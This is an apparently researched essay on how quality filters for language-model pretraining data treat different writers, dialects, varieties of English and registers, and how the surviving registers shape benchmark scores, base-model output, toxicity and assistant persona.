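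Gururangan and colleagues ran the quality filter on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test for people learning English, which trained readers had graded. The correlation between grades and filter scores was only 0.12, so grades could explain about 1.4% of the variation in filter scores. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a group with a tour guide averaged 0.05. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the travel question tends to bring out personal experiences. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because essays on whether students should understand ideas or learn facts scored even lower, at 0.04.

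Among Pulitzer winners, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction and novels, and lower than a collection of fan fiction. Some of the winning books came from Books3, which also supplied part of the reference text, so the classifier may have trained on a few of them. But the gap between genres is a further sign that the filter responds more to the kind of writing than to how good it is.

Some schools may teach writing better than others, but these comparisons make it unlikely that the filter would be a good way to find out.

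Gururangan and colleagues say the filter encodes a language ideology, the sociolinguistic term for the often unspoken beliefs that people use to justify how a society uses and ranks language. One example is the belief that edited standard English is correct and that other varieties are failed attempts at it. OpenAI's developers gave an advantage to people who write like Wikipedia, books and popular links by choosing those sources as their examples of quality, even if they held no view about rural teenagers.

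The people who wrote or selected those examples are unrepresentative of English speakers. Wikipedia's editors are more often men and less often from rural areas. Links posted by Reddit users determined what went into WebText, and in 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. In OpenWebText, an open imitation of WebText, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most.

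Gururangan and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid selecting text, that any rule for selecting it treats some writing as more valuable, and that the right rule depends on what the model is for. They conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose. They apply the same reasoning to their own comparison standards, noting that 84% of Pulitzer Prizes since 1918 had gone to white authors and 84% to men.

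Even if the filter is only meant to improve test results, somebody had to choose the tests too. A better objection is that the researchers trained no language models. Their results show whose articles the filter would discard, but not whether a model trained without those articles would serve their writers any worse.

### Websites whose makers describe themselves

School newspapers are a small part of the web. For *AboutMe*, Li Lucy and colleagues gathered 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page, where the site's creator describes themselves. They picked another page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it. Four were quality classifiers that differed only in their reference text. The others were a filter based on perplexity under a model of Wikipedia, DeepMind's hand-written rules, and four language detectors.

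Developers use very different thresholds, so the researchers looked at one filter that keeps only the top-scoring tenth of pages and another that discards only the bottom-scoring tenth. If scores were unrelated to who made a page, the first filter would keep about 10% of every group's pages and the second would discard about 10%.

They also trained a model to pick out the roles that people claim for themselves, as in "I am a designer and a mother." Some of these roles fared much better than others:

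| Reference text | Share of pages in the top tenth | Share of pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books, as for GPT-3 | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37%, historians 34% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | Game developers 43%, data scientists 35% | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia, as for LLaMA | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
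| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

About a fifth of the pages by people who called themselves "momma," "mama" or "mommy" also scored in the bottom tenth when Wikipedia alone was the reference text.

Topic explains much of this. Home inspectors and realtors write about houses, and the GPT-3-style classifier put 21% of pages from sites about homes in its bottom tenth. If the filter already scored a role high or low, pages with more of that role's typical vocabulary mostly scored even higher or lower. Historians' pages scored higher when they used more of this vocabulary, while realtors' pages scored the same or slightly lower.

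Pages by people in more prestigious occupations got slightly higher scores from all four classifiers and the perplexity filter. The prestige ratings came from an American survey and covered only 59% of the 780 roles. Salaries had no significant link with any of the four classifiers' scores.

The GPT-3-style classifier placed 15% of individuals' pages in the top tenth, compared with 8% of organizations' pages. Lucy and colleagues had expected organizations to do better, since they can often afford professional writers and editors. Organizations run most of the shops and product catalogs, which score badly, and this explains part of the gap. But individuals also scored significantly higher within 46 of the study's 50 topics. Organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

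The exception was the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, where individuals had the advantage in only 16 of the 50 topics. This fits its reference text, because Wikipedia's editors seldom cite personal websites.

This result may be consistent with the lower scores for "I" and "you" in school newspapers, because the two findings compare personal writing with different kinds of text. A personal opinion piece may look less like the reference text than an impersonal one does, but more like it than a list of kitchen cabinets does. Blogs also spread toward both ends of the scale. In a group of sites whose typical words include "blog" and "like," the GPT-3-style classifier put 16% of pages in the top tenth and 16% in the bottom tenth.

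How much such differences matter depends on the rule that uses the scores to decide which pages to keep. Under the GPT-3-style classifier, a page needed a score of only 0.19 to reach the top tenth. OpenAI's random rule would keep a page with that score about 0.5% of the time, and a page with a score near zero 0.2% of the time. If OpenAI's own scores had a similar distribution, a realtor's page in the bottom tenth would have been almost as likely to be kept as one in the middle. The groups that gained would have been those with many pages near the top of the distribution.

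Lucy and colleagues also checked whether websites from richer countries scored higher. Three filters, none of them among the four quality classifiers, showed a weak correlation with gross domestic product. The correlation depended on China, which has a large economy and low scores, and was not significant without it.

Geography mattered more for the language detectors. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to discard a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mix English with another language, and others contain names that the detectors don't recognize as English. For all four detectors, Asia had the lowest scores of any continent, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length. A detector may therefore remove a site in Shanghai from an English corpus before a quality classifier scores it.

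"About" pages rarely state gender or race, so the researchers didn't study either. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) instead counts the people that web pages mention, using a database of public figures to find their gender and origin. A quality filter with WebText-style reference text removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. A filter with Wikipedia as its reference removed 15% and 13%. Both filters also removed a smaller share of mentions of women than of men among people from postcolonial backgrounds. A list of banned words removed more of the mentions of Western women (4.2%) than of Western men (2.3%). A page about a woman may have a male author, so these figures don't measure whose writing the filters keep.

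### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English spoken by many African Americans and some other people. It has its own consistent grammar. In "He be driving," for instance, "be" marks something that happens regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language in 12 pretraining corpora, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and compared it with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia.

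| Corpus | Documents labeled as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-V2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| C4 without its list of banned words | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Hugging Face selected FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb, so comparing the two datasets is close to a before-and-after comparison. The share of labeled documents fell by a factor of about 30. C4's much simpler filter, a list of banned words, removed 37% of the labeled documents but only about 8% of all documents.

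These numbers depend on an automatic detector that other researchers developed on tweets. It estimates how closely a text's words match those associated with different demographic groups. To check it, Deas and colleagues asked three speakers of African American Language with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts it had picked from C4.

| Detector's probability | Texts in which the judges found features of African American Language |
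|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 23.0% |

Weighted by the number of C4 documents in each row, the judges agreed with the detector about 42% of the time, and the detector was least accurate when it was most confident. Many of the texts it misclassified were lists of search terms or names of artists, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% figure covers only about 60,000 of the roughly 281,000 documents counted for C4. The rest presumably had probabilities below 0.5, a range the judges didn't check.

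The judges thought 51% of the C4 texts that did contain features of the variety were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the variety on social media, and most didn't seem to have been written by a person. At least 12% of the labeled documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with known hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk.

The counts are therefore unreliable as absolute amounts. False labels inflate them, and any African American Language that the detector misses lowers them. The thirtyfold drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu is also uncertain. An educational filter would discard lists of search terms whatever dialect they resembled, so part of the drop may come from losing documents that were never in African American Language. Measuring that part would require human judgments of samples from both corpora.

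Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters directly, including FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers, a language detector and a toxicity classifier. They took documents from RedPajama-V2 that the detector had assigned to one variety or the other with a probability of at least 0.8. Of the 16 filters, 13 gave higher average scores to the documents in White Mainstream English.

Two of the other three use Wikipedia as their reference text, which is surprising if an encyclopedic standard is supposed to penalize other dialects especially heavily. The detector's errors suggest one possible explanation, which nobody has tested. If many of the texts it labeled African American are full of musicians' names, they could resemble Wikipedia's articles about music. The Wikipedia classifier in *AboutMe* did favor sites about music, placing 21% of their pages in its top tenth.

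The errors also weaken the other 13 results. Among C4 texts to which the detector assigned a probability of 0.8 or more, the judges had found features of African American Language in less than a third. If the detector does no better on RedPajama-V2, most of the documents it labeled as African American Language are mislabeled. The documents in that group were also about 35% shorter than those in the comparison group. Based on the estimate from school newspapers, that difference alone would account for a gap of roughly 5 points on a GPT-3-style filter. Because Deas and colleagues compared average scores, the test shows which group each filter scores higher but not how many documents it would remove.

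In a second test, Deas and colleagues used texts from known sources: transcripts of recorded conversations, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts above the other two sources, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The lyrics averaged 441 words or tokens and the tweets 20, so short length can't explain the lyrics' low scores. Texts associated with the same variety can therefore score differently depending on their register. However, the test had no matching transcripts in White Mainstream English, so it doesn't show whether dialect affects scores when the register is the same. Transcripts of ordinary conversation are also rare online, and Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may limit the variety's presence in pretraining data more than filtering does.

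### Group, topic, length and register

A classifier scores only the text, so a writer's race or income can affect the score only through the writing. A group's pages can score lower because of their topics, length or register. They can also score lower because of the words and grammar of the group's dialect, which would be the closest thing to a direct penalty on the group.

If rural newspapers score badly because they cover more school dances than elections, a developer could address this by comparing pages only with others on the same topic. That would not help a writer whose grammar lowers the score on every topic.

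Gururangan and colleagues found that an article's topic, length and pronouns affect its score, and that scores also vary with a school's surroundings. But they tested these in separate regressions, and the one for schools includes no features of the articles, so it can't show how much of the gap between rural and urban schools would remain if both wrote about the same things at the same length.

*AboutMe* has the most direct comparison of these influences. Its regression includes topic, length, continent and whether an individual or an organization made the site. For the quality classifiers in particular, many topics had larger effects than any of the other categories. Longer pages also got better scores from every filter in the regression except the perplexity filter. But the regression doesn't measure dialect, and its topics are broad enough to hide differences in register.

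Holding topic constant isn't always right, either, because people write about where they live and the work they do. A regression that compares rural and urban writers only on shared topics leaves out the pages about farming that rural writers lose to the filter. Someone asking whether a corpus represents rural life needs the unadjusted gap, though the adjusted gap is more useful for finding out why the difference exists.

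The rewriting experiment in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* provides some evidence about register from paired texts. A similar test for dialect would ask people who write fluently in two varieties to write the same text in both, at the same length and level of formality. If the scores of these pairs did not differ, a dialect's low retention rate could be entirely due to where people write in it and for what purposes.

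### Other varieties of English and other languages

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compiles 1,813 pairs of matching British and American words and spellings and counts them in six pretraining corpora. American forms were more common in all six. For spelling, their average share was 73% in Wikipedia, 75% in C4, 77% in RefinedWeb and 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels.

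These figures allow only a rough prediction of whether quality filters favor American English, because the researchers didn't compare corpora before and after filtering. If C4 stands in for the crawl, British spellings make up a slightly larger share in Wikipedia than in the crawl (27% versus 25%), but only about half as large a share in BookCorpus (13%). A classifier based on Wikipedia might therefore be neutral or slightly favorable toward British spelling, while one based on novels like those in BookCorpus would give pages that use it lower scores. However, C4 is itself a filtered corpus, and the gap for Wikipedia is small enough that a different sample of the crawl could reverse it.

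In other languages, simple rules have removed a lot of good writing before any classifier scores it. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, applied the same rules to every source and found that most of the discarded documents it sampled were valid text, including classical passages, dictionaries and Arabic in Latin letters. The list of banned words also matched strings inside harmless words, such as *zabūn* ("customer"). Correcting the list recovered 76.4% of the dialect documents it had removed. An earlier Arabic project, *Fanar* (2025), gives an example of a high-quality article that failed one of C4's rules. Its developers also built a classifier with FineWeb-Edu's grading prompt, which applies an American developer's idea of educational value to Arabic pages.

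Creole languages have so little text online that filtering can remove a large share of it. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) describes a search through the documents that the developers of FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb, had set aside as doubtful. Most were unusable, but adding those that passed a check for creole vocabulary would nearly double the Mauritian and Haitian collections. For Lesser Antillean Creole, the set-aside documents that passed outnumbered those that passed in the main collection by more than nine to one.

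An educational classifier can also change how difficult the remaining text is. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used a model to estimate the educational value and school level of Romanian web pages. Before filtering, more than 80% of the data was at primary or middle-school level. Keeping only pages with an educational value of at least 3.5 removed most of the preschool and primary-level documents and raised the share of more advanced ones. Some of the simple pages may have been easy-to-read advertisements. But a filter like this could also discard plain writing for young children, even though FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives its highest marks to pages that a child in grade school can understand.

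## What a model learns from the registers that survive

The mix of registers in a filtered corpus affects a base model only if the model learns different things from different registers. One way to test this is to train a model on a single register.

### One register at a time

Myntti and colleagues took their training data from HPLT v2, a web corpus whose documents an automatic classifier had labeled by register. They used a deduplicated version without the final cleaning rules, because those rules might have removed more of some registers than of others. They sampled up to 100 billion tokens from each register and trained one model of 1.71 billion parameters on each sample, using the architecture and settings of the FineWeb experiments.

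The table gives each model's average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, with every benchmark counted equally. Guessing would give about 31%.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages labeled as both how-to and informational | 46.5% |
| The whole corpus, unsorted | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion, such as reviews, opinion blogs and sermons | 44.7% |
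| How-to text, such as recipes and instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 44.1% |
| Informational description, such as wikis | 43.7% |
| Interactive discussion, such as forums | 43.1% |
| Speech, such as interviews | 42.2% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The model trained on opinion text ranks fourth among the paper's register models, though its score is practically the same as the how-to model's. The news model did surprisingly badly, scoring below the one trained on forum threads, even though professionals write and edit most news and it therefore fits the usual description of high-quality text.

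Each row is a single training run, so gaps of a few tenths of a point may be noise. The samples also differ in more than register. How-to pages cover different topics from news reports, and forum pages may contain more leftover menus and signatures than recipes do. The corpus had too few lyrics and poems to fill the sample, so that model trained on the same 20 billion tokens about five times. But it was already doing poorly in the first pass, which suggests that repetition wasn't the main problem.

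### Mixtures and separate abilities

The unsorted corpus did better than any of the nine main registers alone. Myntti and colleagues then tried mixtures, starting with equal parts of how-to text, descriptions, and pages labeled both how-to and informational. They added one register at a time and kept the parts equal.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The starting mixture | 46.6% |
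| With opinion | 47.5% |
| With opinion and narrative | 47.2% |
| With opinion, narrative and discussion | 46.4% |
| With opinion, narrative, discussion and speech | 46.5% |
| FineWeb, for comparison | 46.6% |

Opinion text raised the score by about a point, and discussion lowered it by almost as much. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens in total, so adding discussion cut the share of each other register from a fifth to a sixth. The score may have dropped because forum threads are less useful, by these benchmarks, than the text they displaced, rather than because they harm a model.

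The averages don't show how much the results differed between abilities. The how-to model beat almost all the others on PIQA, which tests knowledge of everyday physical tasks, and on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to predict what probably happens next, but it was among the worst on MMLU's exam questions. The model trained on informational description had the best results on MMLU and on both sets of school science questions, but low or middling results elsewhere.

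Narrative text helped with SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, and with WinoGrande, a test of working out whom or what a pronoun refers to. The model trained on it barely beat guessing on the harder science questions. Stories show people reacting to one another, which would explain the social result, but the effect is small. Even the models that improved most on SIQA gained only about 3 points between the first measurement, after 2 billion tokens, and the last.

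The nine benchmarks don't measure tone, because they are multiple-choice tests and the model doesn't have to write anything. The lyrics model might write the best verse of any model, but this wouldn't raise its score because none of the benchmarks involves poetry. Myntti and colleagues make this point too, and say that a low score doesn't make lyrical ability worthless.

### How the choice of benchmarks shapes the corpus

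Developers choose quality filters largely by benchmark scores, and many benchmarks resemble exams, which reward text that states facts. Registers that teach a model to console someone, tell a joke or argue with a friend add nothing to the score, so a filter that discards them can look better. Developers then compare the next filter with the one they chose on much the same tests, so they never see that the model lacks these abilities.

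The way developers choose benchmarks adds to the problem. Myntti and colleagues report that Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, wanted tests on which small models improve steadily and scores vary little between measurements. These criteria are sensible, since a noisy test can't distinguish two filters, but they favor abilities that are easy to score in a small model over those that are hard to score, such as a good bedside manner.

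Myntti and colleagues' results show how much the weighting matters. Their evaluation software treats each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate benchmark, so MMLU supplies 57 of the 65 scores in the default average. The researchers counted MMLU once for their main results but published both averages.

| Register | Each benchmark counted once | Rank of 12 | MMLU counted 57 times | Rank of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
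| Informational description | 43.7% | 6 | 33.4% | 1 |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% | 2 | 33.0% | 2 |
| Opinion | 44.7% | 3 (tied) | 31.8% | 3 |
| News only | 41.8% | 9 | 30.5% | 5 |
| How-to text | 44.7% | 3 (tied) | 29.4% | 9 |

Counting each benchmark once makes instructions look more valuable than wikis or news. The default average reverses this order, and the model trained on informational description scores higher than every mixture. Neither average is inherently correct, so a developer has to decide how much weight to give a school science question relative to a question about folding a towel, and that decision affects which registers seem worth keeping.

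*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* has further evidence that filtering moves a corpus toward the tests. The researchers plotted their classifier's numerical representations of web pages on a two-dimensional map. Pages with higher classifier scores lay closer to common benchmark questions, with several different reference texts. A two-dimensional map leaves out most of the information in those representations, so it shows a general drift but not which features of the pages caused it.

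Models trained on opinion text, which is full of personal judgments, did well on these benchmarks, especially CommonsenseQA. Yet Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier discarded most personal blogs and nearly all user reviews. Losing this kind of text might partly explain why a model trained on FineWeb-Edu did worse on CommonsenseQA than one trained on FineWeb. If so, the problem is more that the filter removes text that helps on the benchmarks than the benchmarks themselves. However, the two studies sort pages differently, and nobody has tested this explanation by putting the reviews and blogs back.

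### Are the gains real?

Defenders of quality filters can reply that models learn less from much of the discarded text. The models trained on advertisements and machine translation did poorly on all nine benchmarks, including the social and everyday ones. Giving more weight to social reasoning would probably not restore the product pages that FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers discard.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), an older study, supports this reply with a wider set of questions. The researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with the classifier behind Google's PaLM, which favors text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They then trained each model further to answer questions and compared the results with those of a model first trained on unfiltered C4. They also tried an inverse filter,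 which removed the highest-scoring pages.

| Questions | Filter keeps 91% | Filter keeps 46% | Inverse filter keeps 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | +6.4% | +0.8% | −2.7% |
| Biomedical | +6.1% | +1.7% | −2.2% |
| Common sense | +4.7% | +2.0% | +1.2% |
| Web | +0.7% | +0.8% | −4.5% |
| Books | −2.2% | −6.7% | +2.1% |
| Average of all seven categories | +2.5% | +0.7% | −3.1% |

Mild filtering helped with common sense nearly as much as with academic questions. Stricter filtering eliminated most of these gains, as in Gao's earlier experiments. The books result is odd because the classifier is supposed to favor writing that resembles books. But that category contains only one set of questions, so the result may reflect that set more than books in general.

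Even a real gain may last only up to a certain scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which data would give the best model if compute were unlimited. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, ran five filters on it, and trained models of many sizes for different lengths of time on each version. The strictest filter reproduced DCLM-Baseline and left 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens. Longer training therefore meant repeating the data, many times in the strictly filtered versions.

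The comparison used loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic texts. At 15 million parameters, training on unfiltered text never matched the loss achieved with four of the five filters. At 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave a lower loss than all five. Since C4 and FineWeb-Edu are themselves filtered web text, the test should have favored filtering, if anything.

The researchers also added documents whose words they had shuffled at random. The small model got worse, but most of the 330-million-parameter models trained on such documents did better than the one trained without them. A shuffled page about France still puts "France" and "Paris" together, and a large enough model can apparently learn from that without getting worse at normal sentences. A rambling forum thread should be even easier to learn from.

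Mohri and colleagues estimate that the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl in DCLM's pool could overtake a mildly filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The usual approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6NM

where N is the number of training tokens, counting repeats, and M is the number of parameters. A model with 10 trillion parameters would reach 10³⁰ operations after going through the pool about 70 times. The estimate extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, so it is very uncertain.

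Still, the result limits what the smaller experiments can establish. Myntti and colleagues trained a fairly small model for one pass over most of their data, and filtering helps most under those conditions. A register that seems to waste tokens there may be worth keeping in a much larger run.

### Tracing generated text back to its corpus

Studying a model's tone requires looking at what it writes, since benchmarks show only which answers it prefers. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) asked whether the corpus a text came from can be identified from the text itself, and whether the corpus a model trained on can be identified from the text it generates.

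A small language model of 160 million parameters was trained further on labeled texts, 160 million tokens from each corpus, to identify which corpus a text came from. On unseen texts from C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, it was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. All three corpora consist of web pages from Common Crawl that went through similar filtering rules and deduplication.

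People are much worse than the classifier at telling which corpus a text came from. Two machine-learning researchers studied examples from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 100 texts, which took them an hour and a half on average. They got 63% right, while the classifier got 87% on the same pair of corpora.

To find out what the classifier relied on, Mansour and Heckel used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the C4 and FineWeb texts, then trained new classifiers on the rewritten versions.

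| Version of the texts | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten with few line breaks, lists or other formatting | 66.0% |
| Original wording, formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Layout explains much of the difference between these two corpora, but the classifier still distinguishes them well above chance when either the layout is removed or most of the wording is replaced. It must be combining several weak clues, and manner of writing may be one of them.

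For quality filtering, the most useful comparison is between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because only the educational classifier separates them. Here the accuracy was 78%. No method could reach 100%, since FineWeb-Edu's pages come from FineWeb. If they make up about 9% of it, a classifier that knew exactly which pages had passed the filter would label every FineWeb-Edu text correctly but would also claim 9% of the FineWeb texts for FineWeb-Edu. Its accuracy would be

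(100% + 91%) / 2 = 95.5%

The filter leaves a recognizable mark, but a general-purpose classifier detects it imperfectly. The mark also includes topic, so a classifier could do fairly well by looking only for science and education.

### Three models and their habits

Mansour and Heckel generated text with three base models, each trained on a single corpus, and prompted each model with only one token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora identified the correct corpus for 89.2% of the generated texts, nearly the same as its accuracy on real pages from the three corpora (89.8%).

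| Model | Corpus | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | RefinedWeb | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| DCLM-7B | DCLM-Baseline | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Hugging Face's test model | FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 350 billion |

The classifier had not been trained on generated text, so the features it used to recognize a corpus must also have been present in the model's output. This is good evidence that a base model writes in ways typical of its training corpus when the prompt contains almost no information.

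The sample texts in the paper suggest that models pick up register, among other things, from their training data. One of Falcon's samples is a house advertisement that opens with an estate agent announcing a sale. DCLM-7B produced a first-person account of someone struggling with a math exercise. Both samples from the FineWeb-Edu model, one about malformed blood vessels and the other about an experiment on DNA, are impersonal and don't contain "I," "we" or "you." The medical sample describes an acquired condition as usually present at birth, so the model learned the tone of a health page better than its content. There are only two samples per model, so they can illustrate the effect but not measure it.

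The accuracy figure depends partly on blank lines in the extracted text, so it can't show how much of the resemblance comes from the quality classifiers. DCLM's developers extracted text from web pages with a tool that often inserts blank lines between sentences, which makes their corpus easy to spot. The classifier distinguished DCLM from RefinedWeb 99% of the time, but RefinedWeb from FineWeb-Edu only 84.7% of the time. A classifier that recognized DCLM almost every time and separated the other two at that lower rate would average about 89.5%, close to the reported result for real pages.

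RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu differ in their rules and mix of topics as well as in the educational filter. The models also differ in size and length of training. The starting token could have leaked information about the corpus too, because Mansour and Heckel drew it from the tokens that begin documents in the model's own corpus. A corpus with many diary entries would supply "I" more often, so its model would start in a diary's voice more often.

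Another classifier could tell generated text from real pages of the same corpus about 90% of the time, so the models evidently add patterns of their own. Generated text can resemble one corpus more than two others without being very close to it.

In another experiment, Mansour and Heckel used two models of 1.3 billion parameters, trained on known mixtures of sources such as books, Wikipedia, computer code and web pages. They generated 2,048 texts from each model, starting from a random token, and had a classifier assign each text to a source. The proportions were close to those of the training mixture, apart from some confusion between C4 and other pages from Common Crawl. Without a real prompt, a model seems to produce each kind of text about as often as it occurred in training.

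If this holds for registers within web text, we can roughly predict the effect of a quality filter. FineWeb-Edu's classifier roughly quadrupled the share of knowledge articles in Wettig and colleagues' corpus but left personal blogs as the largest format. Without a prompt, a model trained on the filtered text should then produce about four times as many encyclopedia-like texts as one trained on the unfiltered text, but it should still write plenty of blog posts. A base model would write in a range of tones by default, and the filter would change how often each one appears.

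The traces of a corpus also remained detectable after some post-training. A classifier choosing between RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline was right on 99% of original pages and 97.4% of the base models' texts. After developers trained both models on example instructions and answers, the classifier was still right on 89.1% of their texts. The blank lines may again account for much of this. The models were also prompted with a single token rather than a user's question.

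### An early measurement of toxic output

Longpre and colleagues had already measured how often models trained on differently filtered data produce insults, profanity, threats and sexually explicit text. Their comparison is better controlled than the one with Falcon and DCLM-7B, because their models had the same size and training setup and differed only in how the researchers had filtered C4. They gave each model prompts likely to draw out toxic continuations and scored the results automatically with Google's Perspective API.

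Filtering for quality made toxic continuations more common. This surprised the researchers, who had found that quality and toxicity scores were not closely aligned. In their data, documents with high toxicity scores also tended to have higher quality scores. Books are the clearest example, since a novel may contain swearing and sex in well-edited sentences.

Experiments with the Pile, a corpus of separate sources, fit this explanation. Removing books lowered the toxicity score of the model's output by 6.2%, and removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. The balance of registers in a corpus can affect how rude a model's text is, although these changes were small and came from comparing single training runs.

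However, books can't fully explain the results for C4. The inverse filter, which removed the pages most like Wikipedia and books, also increased toxic output. If toxicity simply rose with the quality score, removing the highest-scoring pages should have reduced it. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score isn't enough to explain the behavior. A filter aimed directly at toxicity cut toxic output by about half at its strictest setting, but it also made answers to unrelated questions slightly worse.

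The study shows that a quality filter can change the tone of a base model's text in a way nobody intended. But its prompts encouraged bad language, so it measured how a model responds to provocation rather than its default tone. Perspective was also trained on online forum comments and sometimes labels neutral text as toxic, which could distort a comparison between registers.

### A direct test of tone

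Researchers could measure a quality filter's effect on tone by comparing otherwise identical base models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and counting pronouns, hedges and other markers in the text they write. A brief search found no study that does this. In the nearest evidence, which is indirect, Penedo and colleagues trained such a pair and found that the FineWeb-Edu model was much worse at predicting tweets. That result does not show that the model's own writing sounds less like tweets.

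To separate topic from manner, the experiment would need a third model, trained on random FineWeb pages in the same topic proportions as FineWeb-Edu. Wettig and colleagues used this substitution for benchmarks. If the third model sounded like the FineWeb-Edu model, the change in tone would come from the choice of topics. If it sounded more like the FineWeb model, the filter would be changing tone in some other way.

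Each model should have several training runs, because even thousands of texts from a single run can't show how much results vary between runs. The compute required is manageable. Myntti and colleagues needed 10,752 GPU hours to train one model on 100 billion tokens, so training each of the three models three times would take about 97,000 GPU hours.

The prompts matter as much as the models. In one condition, every model would start from the same beginning-of-document marker, so no opening word would hint at a register. In another, all would continue the same neutral headings, such as "Treating a burn," which fix the topic but leave the tone open. Openings like "Last Sunday I" would test whether a model can write in a specific register when prompted to. A FineWeb-Edu model that continued them in a convincing blogger's voice would still be able to produce that register, even if it rarely did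 so in the other two conditions.

The sampling method should allow unlikely words. Many programs discard them to make the output more fluent, which could exaggerate a model's tendency to use its most common register.

Researchers would then count first-person and second-person pronouns, questions, hedges and boosters per 1,000 words, rate formality and sentiment, and label the register of every text. The labels make it possible to split a difference between two models into two parts. Let p and q be the shares of a register in the output of the FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models, and let m and m′ be the rates of some marker, such as "I," in that register. If all texts have the same length, then summing over registers gives

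difference = Σ (q − p) m + Σ q (m′ − m)

The first sum is the effect of choosing different registers. The second is the effect of writing differently within each one. Suppose the results looked like this:

| | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blog posts | 25% | 15% |
| "I" per 1,000 words in blog posts | 40 | 36 |
| "I" per 1,000 words in other texts | 5 | 4 |
| "I" per 1,000 words overall | 13.75 | 8.8 |

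The overall rate of "I" falls by 4.95, with 3.5 of the drop coming from writing fewer blog posts and 1.45 from using "I" less within both kinds of text. With numbers like these, most of the change in tone would disappear when a prompt specified the register. If the drop within each kind of text were larger, a user would notice the difference even when asking both models for a blog post.

Testing existing models first would take less compute. Myntti and colleagues have a model for each register and plan further research with them. Generating text from the opinion, how-to and discussion models would show how strongly default tone follows the training register when the training data differ as much as possible. If pronouns and hedges hardly differed even between these models, the much milder change that a quality filter makes would be unlikely to matter.

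## From base model to assistant: persona, opinions and tone

Most people use assistants rather than base models, so a filter's effect on tone reaches them only if it survives post-training. Post-training could erase, preserve or reverse that effect, depending partly on what it does with the voices the base model has already learned.

### Many speakers in one model

One answer is that post-training selects one of the voices the model learned in pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on a blog run by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They don't claim the idea is original, and they credit several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulators of characters.

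*The persona selection model* formally describes pretraining as teaching a model a distribution over personas, and post-training as providing evidence about one character, the assistant. Each example answer raises the probability of the kinds of character who would give that answer and lowers the probability of other kinds. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further.

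Some of the evidence comes from narrow training that had broad side effects. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it could answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Bird names contain no information about the number of states, but a person who uses the old names probably lived in the past. If models infer a speaker from small clues like this, training them on a certain style of writing could change more than their style.

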